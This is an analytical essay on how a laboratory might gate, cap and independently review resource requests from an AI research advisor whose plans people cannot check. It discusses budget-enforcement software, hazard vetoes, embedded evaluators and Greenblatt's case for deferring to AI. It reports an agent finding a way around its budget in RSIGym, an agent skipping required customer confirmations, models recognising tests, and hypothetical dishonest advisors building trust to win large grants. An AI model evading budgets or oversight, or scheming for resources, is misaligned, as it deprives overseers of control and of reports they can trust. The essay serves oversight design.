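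In *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, Prince (2019), who managed a NASA cost office, found no improvement in the projects' own estimates. He compared 13 missions that had JCL analysis with 25 that did not. After the preliminary design, development costs grew by an average of 28.0% with the analysis and 27.5% without it. Schedules slipped by 29.1% and 27.7%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

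Both sets of results can be right. Prince measured growth from the project team's estimate, while NASA's more favourable figures start from the agency's official budget, which includes extra reserves. The policy may therefore have led NASA to set more realistic budgets without making its engineers better at predicting costs. Realistic budgets help a funder, because she can plan around the larger figure, but they don't show that the analysis makes projects cheaper.

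Results since 2009 have been mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 53 major projects that had finished or nearly finished development. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that 30 kept development costs less than 15% above budget. Three projects connected with NASA's Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon accounted for almost half of all overruns. A funder's total losses may therefore depend mainly on whether it can stop a few very large projects.

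The best evidence for the Energy Department's gates concerns peer review, in which outside experts examine a project as it goes along. In 2008, GAO found that frequent peer reviews had helped the department's Office of Science catch problems early, according to GAO's July 2026 report *DOE Project Streamlining*. GAO removed the office from its list of high-risk programmes the next year. This is fairly weak evidence of causation, because the office may also have had easier projects than the parts of the department that build nuclear facilities.

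### Do gates cause too much delay?

Laboratory directors have complained for years that the reviews take too long. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Wright (2025) ordered the department to raise the limit on projects it could delegate to the national laboratories from $50 million to $300 million. Physics Today's *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* reports that the laboratory directors had proposed the new figure. Leading Democrats on the committees that fund the department feared that the higher limit would lead to overruns and delays. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) describes the wider reform as a way for scientists to spend less time on "duplicative, burdensome processes".

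The August 2026 order puts much of this into effect. The department used to require yearly peer reviews for projects of $100 million or more, but now requires them only above $300 million. The threshold for external budget reviews rose in the same way. Projects of $100 million or more still need independent cost estimates, because Congress has required them in its annual spending laws since 2011.

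The complaint about delay is plausible, since officials told GAO that laboratory directors were already reviewing the documents they then sent to Washington. But the Office of Science had no estimate of how much time or money the change would save, and GAO found that the department had set no specific goals for judging it. It is too early to know whether projects will go better or worse.

The director can at least calculate how long a delay a gate justifies. Suppose she pauses the campaign after spending $15 million of the $50 million and checks the simulations. Sound plans pass this check 95% of the time, and unsound plans that got through the pilot pass it half the time. Without misuse, the extra gate raises the plan's average value from $19.5 million to $21 million. If every year of delay reduces the benefit by 10%, a review longer than about five months cancels the gain. With a 0.5% chance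 of misuse that requires the full grant, the gate raises the value from $6 million to about $12 million, which would justify a delay of almost two years.

An AI's campaign may be over in weeks, so if a gate takes months, the delay would often outweigh the benefit. The laboratory can avoid much of the delay by agreeing on the conditions in advance and having software pause the computing until staff confirm that the plan has met them.

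### What staging cannot fix

Some experiments work only at full scale. A funder who treated LIGO's first detectors as a pilot would have stopped before the project detected gravitational waves. In the $50 million example, a pilot with a 20% false-pass rate is worth its cost only if it passes at least 34% of true claims. If no small version of an experiment can meet that threshold, the director can still test parts of it, as the builders of the Superconducting Super Collider did with prototype magnets. If she can't test enough of the parts, she has to decide based on the starting probability alone, which would need to be at least 12.5%, or 25% if there is a 0.5% chance of misuse.

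Gates also fail when nobody is willing to use them. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students allocate research money between a company's divisions. Students gave more money to a division that was doing badly if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had. A director who approved the first stage of a campaign may feel the same pressure to rescue it.

A gap in the Energy Department's system can add to this pressure by letting a project buy equipment with long delivery times before officials have fixed its final budget. Buying early can save months, but by the time of the main decision the department may already own expensive parts that are useful only for that project.

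NASA's rules require a response to cost overruns but do not require the project to stop. GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains that NASA must report to Congress when development costs are likely to exceed the budget by 15%. If the overrun is above 30%, work can continue beyond a certain time only if Congress authorises the project again. The Orion crew capsule overran its $6.8 billion development budget by about $3.5 billion, and NASA kept building it. Continuing may have been the right choice, since Orion carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, but the case shows that a threshold for reporting is much weaker than a rule for stopping.

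Even a director who ignores past spending, as she should, can end up paying far too much. Suppose an advisor asks for $20 million to finish its work, and after each payment says it needs another $20 million. If the director still believes there is a 10% chance of a $400 million result, each request appears to have an expected net gain of $20 million. After five payments she has spent $100 million on a prospect she valued at $40 million. Her mistake is to leave the probability at 10% after the advisor has repeatedly been wrong about how much it needs.

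Small grants can also add up across projects. Twenty grants of $2.5 million buy as much compute as one grant of $50 million, but each might be too small to need a review. The Energy Department deals with a version of this problem by requiring officials to review any attempt to split off part of an approved project, which it treats as a departure from the project's agreed plan.

### Rules for stopping

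At each gate, the director should compare the remaining cost with the remaining benefit, using an updated probability of success. In the main example, the probability after a successful pilot is 33%. If the campaign then misses a milestone that sound plans miss 20% of the time and unsound ones 80% of the time, the probability falls to 11%. Leaving misuse aside, the campaign is still worth finishing if it needs $30 million more, because the break-even probability is then 30/400 = 7.5%. If it needs $50 million more, she should stop. A second miss of the same kind would lower the probability to 3%, and she should then stop unless the work can be finished for less than about $12 million.

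She should write down these conditions before the pilot begins, while she has nothing to defend. For the $50 million request, they might be:

- The laboratory refuses the main grant if the pilot misses its pass mark, and allows a second attempt only if there is evidence of a fault such as a broken instrument.
- The campaign pauses if it misses a milestone or if its expected total cost rises by 15%, and resumes only if the updated calculation supports it.
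- The campaign also pauses if the advisor says that the task has become impossible, since acting on such warnings saved resources in Lin and colleagues' tests.
- Any use of the resources outside the stated plan stops the campaign at once, whatever its scientific results.

The last rule should not depend on an expected-value calculation. The advisor's explanation for the unplanned use may be as hard to check as the original plan, and a good scientific result would not make a second incident less likely.

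### A cap on the total

By the same calculation, if the chance of misuse is 0.5%, the plan is worth starting only if the main campaign is likely to cost less than about $72 million. The $70 million the director set aside, including her reserve, is just within that limit.

She should measure growth against the original budget, because measuring against a revised one hides earlier overruns, as happened with the Mars Science Laboratory. The Energy Department does this for its largest increases. Once a project's total growth exceeds $250 million or 50% of its original budget, whichever is less, only the department's deputy secretary can approve the change.

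A strict cap on money would have stopped three of the ten campaigns in the reference class before they finished, and one of them might have needed only a few million dollars more. For ordinary spending, it seems better to treat the cap as a point where the campaign stops unless someone makes a new case for continuing. The director should grant exceptions rarely, because an advisor that learns to expect them has less reason to give an accurate budget.

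For compute and dangerous materials, the cap should be firm, because the possible harm depends on how much the advisor controls at one time. The laboratory should count toward the cap everything the advisor holds across its projects, including pilots and grants to other copies of the same model. It can also require the advisor to give up one block of compute before it receives the next. A campaign could then use $50 million of computing over a year without the advisor ever controlling more than a small part of it at once. The cap offers little protection if a small part is enough to cause the harm, or if the advisor can copy its work to machines the laboratory does not control.

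## Who should decide, and within what limits?

The director's caps and stopping rules work only if enforced. Software already enforces them for small requests. An AI agent may submit dozens of computing jobs in one project, and no person could consider each one.

### Requests that software grants or refuses

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a system that turns published AI papers into research tasks. Agents build each task by reproducing the paper's experiments. They submitted 239,506 computing jobs for the first 1,000 papers, and no human reviewed any of the papers. Every job had to pass Nexus, a program that runs outside the agents and rejects any job that would exceed the project's remaining budget of chip time, take more machines at once than the project may hold, or use a type of machine the project has no permission for.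 Lu and colleagues built Nexus because they did not think instructions alone would keep an agent within budget.

Each paper could use up to 70 hours of chip time. Half of them used 0.4 hours or less, and all 1,000 together used 2,286 hours, about 3% of what Nexus would have allowed. A person still has to choose a sensible limit for Nexus to enforce.

Nexus also shows an agent the latest results of a long job at set intervals, with a prompt to continue or stop. If the agent does not answer, the job continues. That default is reasonable for cheap experiments, but a laboratory running a $50 million campaign should have the job stop unless the agent chooses to continue.

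In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents get $500 to improve a language model, and a single authorisation service checks every paid request against the agent's permissions and balance. When the money runs out, the service stops even a training run in progress. In one run, an agent found a way around the budget, and the researchers stopped it after a separate monitoring agent raised an alert.

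Meng and colleagues also repeated four runs with $1,000. Three of the four scores improved, two of them only slightly. In the fourth run, the agent spent $869 instead of $440 and did worse. These are single runs, so chance may explain the differences, but the service approved the spending whether or not it improved the score.

Budgets also need a rule for when agents delegate work. In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), an agent that hands a task to a second agent must pay for it out of its own allowance. An advisor with $10 million that gives $4 million to a copy of itself has $6 million left. Without this rule, ten copies could each spend the same $10 million. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have raised its own allowance by giving a copy a negative amount. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version, but the mistake suggests that a laboratory should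 test its spending controls as carefully as its advisor.

Concordat can also reserve a step for a person, so that the agent can ask for approval but cannot give it. Sikaroudi tested a similar restriction with simulated airline customers who pressed an agent to skip a required confirmation. An agent that had the rule only in its instructions changed bookings without a clear "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. The agent under Concordat never did, because the software withheld the booking tools until the customer said yes. That perfect score was partly guaranteed because the software and the scoring used the same definition of a yes, so the first agent's failure rate is the more useful finding.

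All of these gates check the amount and type of resource an agent requests. They cannot assess whether an experiment is worth running, and they reveal little about its purpose. A meter records ten thousand hours of computing the same way whether the advisor is simulating alloys or doing something else. A list of permitted resources narrows the possible uses, but whoever writes the list must have a purpose in mind.

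### Hazards that no promised benefit should outweigh

A cheap vial of a deadly virus would pass a budget gate, and it might pass an expected-value test too. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million. The advisor says it also has a 5% chance of leading to a discovery worth $3 billion, for an expected gain of $150 million. By this calculation, the laboratory should go ahead. But nobody can check the 5%, and if the reviewers objected, the advisor could claim 10%. A hazard limit therefore wouldn't constrain the advisor if a large enough uncheckable benefit could override it. The accident would also hurt people who had no say in the grant.

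For dangerous materials and some experiments, a separate group should review the hazard, and the officials who want the result should not be able to overrule a refusal. American rules for federally funded research on human subjects work this way. A university's officials may not approve a study that its ethics board has rejected, though they may reject one that the board has approved. The board also weighs risks against expected benefits. A group reviewing an AI advisor's request should count only the benefits that people can confirm for themselves.

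Biology has the most developed rules. Under the US select agent regulations, a laboratory must register with the government before it holds most listed pathogens and toxins. Everyone with access needs a security check, and certain experiments need specific approval. These rules come from a 2002 law and apply regardless of who funds the work.

The rules attached to federal funding are less settled. A policy requiring extra review of research that could make pathogens more dangerous was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also gave the office 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework on synthetic DNA. Under that framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers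 that compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The office missed both deadlines and had published neither replacement by the end of 2025. A laboratory therefore has to confirm which rules are in force before it approves such a request, and it needs its own rules for when the official ones are in doubt.

Lists of known dangers also have gaps. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some suppliers' screening software missed them. Software updates closed most of the gap. A superhuman advisor might ask for something whose danger is on no list, and the advisor might not know about the danger either. Reviewers should treat an unfamiliar organism or compound as hazardous until a small, contained test suggests otherwise.

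The main objection to a firm veto is that it can block dangerous research that would prevent greater harm, such as vaccine development that requires a live virus. The objection is valid, but the hazard reviewers can reduce the problem by looking for a safer way to get the same result, such as using a weakened strain, and by approving the work if people who understand it agree that there is no safer way.

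Most of the $50 million campaign would need no hazard review, because simulating ten thousand compositions exposes no one to toxic material. The six samples, however, could be toxic. If one contained beryllium, whose dust can cause a serious lung disease, the reviewers should be able to stop that sample even if its simulation results are promising.

### Who can be independent?

The director's laboratory would gain prestige, and perhaps a patent, from a new material. Her staff may hope to use the new computers, and the advisor's developer wants a satisfied customer. Outside assessors have less to gain, but they help only if they can see enough to judge the request and are free to publish unwelcome findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms for access and publication with groups that assess the safety of their models. Assessing a model differs from assessing a resource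 request, but the conflict of interest is similar.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that new ones need its approval to publish reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

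Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

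METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Like Hardwig's layperson, its readers must still accept the conclusions without the reasons. They are better off than the director in one respect, because Anthropic's own researchers saw the same evidence and could object if METR had misread it.

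METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's conditions. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish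 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised an employee's level of access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that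 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even the terms at Anthropic are inadequate because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself disclosed the social ties. The point about revocable authority seems the hardest to answer. METR's published disagreement is good evidence that it speaks freely now, but nobody knows whether it would keep its access after a much more damaging report.

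A laboratory should appoint its assessors for a fixed term, so that it cannot dismiss them halfway through a critical review. Their fee should not depend on the verdict and should ideally come from a body that gains nothing from the campaign. They should have the right to tell the public when the laboratory has withheld something important.

Assessors also need to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Similarly, an assessor who sees only the final request cannot tell how many other plans the advisor considered or how the budget changed between drafts.

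The assessors should advise on the grant, and a named person at the laboratory should make the decision and answer for it, but a refusal by the hazard reviewers should be final. The hazard reviewers should also include outsiders. American biosafety committees, which review genetic engineering experiments, have long had to include at least two people with no other tie to the institution, although two members of a committee of five can still be outvoted.

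### Too many requests to judge

An advisor that can write a proposal in minutes can send more proposals than any panel can read. Even if the panel never tired, a larger share of the requests it approved would be bad if the extra requests were mostly bad. For example, reviewers might approve 90% of good requests and 5% of bad ones. If ten of 100 requests were good, about two-thirds of the approved requests would be good, but if ten of 1,000 were good, only about 15% would be.

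One response is to limit how many requests each person may send. For example, a laboratory could accept at most five a year from any one person and require that person to explain each request to the panel. The total could still be large if many people each sent a few.

A limit per AI agent would work even less well, since a laboratory can run as many copies as it likes. The limit should apply to the people who sponsor the requests. Even when no human understands the reasoning behind a plan, its sponsor could explain what the result is for, which parts people have checked and what would count as failure. Having to explain this would probably discourage careless requests.

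The laboratory could also deduct part of the advisor's computing allowance for each request. If each request uses 1% of the initial allowance, the advisor can make at most 100. Unlike a fine, this limits requests even if the deductions do not deter the advisor, because the allowance runs out.

Any limit on requests makes the advisor or its sponsor choose which ones to send. Kanke's results suggest that models are poor at picking the best of their own proposals, so some good ones will never reach the panel. The laboratory could have the advisor record the requests it held back, then review a few chosen at random. If these are as good as the ones it sent, either the limit is too strict or the selection is no better than chance.

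### Three positions on uncheckable requests

The most cautious position is to fund nothing that people do not understand. The best argument for it is that a patient, dishonest advisor's record looks as good as an honest one's, but people who understand a plan can look for a hidden purpose without relying on that record. The rule also gives developers a reason to build advisors that can explain themselves. And it is harder to weaken than a numerical threshold, because a persuasive advisor can easily move a director's estimate from 10% to 15%.

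The rule, if read strictly, would though have kept ether out of operating theatres in the 1840s, when surgeons could see that it worked but did not know how. The rule also depends on people knowing when they have understood something, but Recchia and colleagues found that questioning a model made people more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

A second position is to grant resources in stages, in proportion to the evidence so far, with a cap on the total. The surgeons could defend ether on these grounds, since they watched one patient wake up before they treated the next. Under this rule, a director does not have to decide in advance whether AI advisors are trustworthy. A good advisor's grants grow, and the laboratory discovers an incompetent one while the sums are small. But this process reliably produces evidence only of competence, so a dishonest advisor willing to wait could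 still earn the largest grants.

The third position is to defer broadly once an AI has shown that it deserves trust. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which is about managing the dangers of AI itself. He argues that refusing to defer to AI systems will become less competitive as they improve, and that people will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems. If there is no time for anything safer, he thinks the best option is probably to let AIs do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, handling outside threats and choosing a strategy. People would keep control of long-term decisions about values.

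Although Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs in some circumstances, he writes that doing so in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. He requires that the AIs not scheme against people and that they do honest, competent work on messy problems where nobody can check the answer. For most of the essay, he assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming and with models that behave differently in tests. He hopes that AIs that start out good enough would improve their own alignment and judgment and pass these improvements on to their successors. He is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how hard it is to make AIs that are good enough to start with.

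Greenblatt's argument offers only limited support for deferring to the director's advisor. He would defer first to AIs that are no more capable than top human experts, because people can oversee them more easily and they are less likely to be schemers. An advisor whose reasoning no expert can follow is already more capable than that. However, he expects those first AIs to help decide whether to trust more capable ones. A laboratory could similarly ask a weaker, better-tested system to judge the advisor's request. This would help only if the weaker system could follow reasoning that humans cannot. The laboratory would have to test that ability by giving the system flawed plans.

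### What the disagreement depends on

The three positions differ partly over what is lost by waiting. In the search for a material worth $400 million, a successful pilot has raised the chance of success to one in three, so granting the $50 million now gains $83 million on average. If the laboratory could instead wait until its specialists understood the plan and knew whether it would work, it would pay only for a sound plan. Waiting would be better as long as the delay removed less than a quarter of the benefit. If each year of delay removes a tenth of the original benefit, the specialists have two and a half years.

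The risk of misuse makes waiting more attractive. With a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion loss, granting the request now gains only $33 million on average. If understanding the plan would also reveal any misuse, waiting is better unless the delay reduces the benefit by more than about 62%. These figures favour the cautious position more than its critics might expect, but they assume that the specialists will eventually understand the plan. If they never do, waiting has the same result as refusing the request.

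Rivals can make delay more harmful. If a competitor would patent the material within a year, the laboratory could lose most of the benefit by waiting, but if the competitor would publish it, the laboratory would lose some prestige and society would lose very little. A director should therefore ask what a rival would do with the result before she treats a race as a reason to hurry. She should not relax a hazard review because a rival is hurrying, since a second laboratory working with a dangerous virus adds a second chance of an accident. Greenblatt's case is different because the rival's AI may be the danger, and then waiting is also risky.

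The positions differ most over whether anyone can show that an AI is trustworthy. The evidence so far is against relying on such a demonstration. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and METR's reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This is a serious problem for broad deference and for large grants under the second position, but it matters much less when the advisor can do little harm.

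A laboratory can treat different requests differently. Greenblatt describes partial deference, in which people defer to an AI on some tasks and keep control of others. The director could let her advisor choose the order of its simulations without approval, because each one uses little compute and the software prevents the advisor from exceeding its allotment. She could release the rest of the compute in proportion to the evidence. For a hazardous sample, she could require that people understand what the laboratory would be making and how it could go wrong, even if they cannot follow the advisor's reasons for requesting it.
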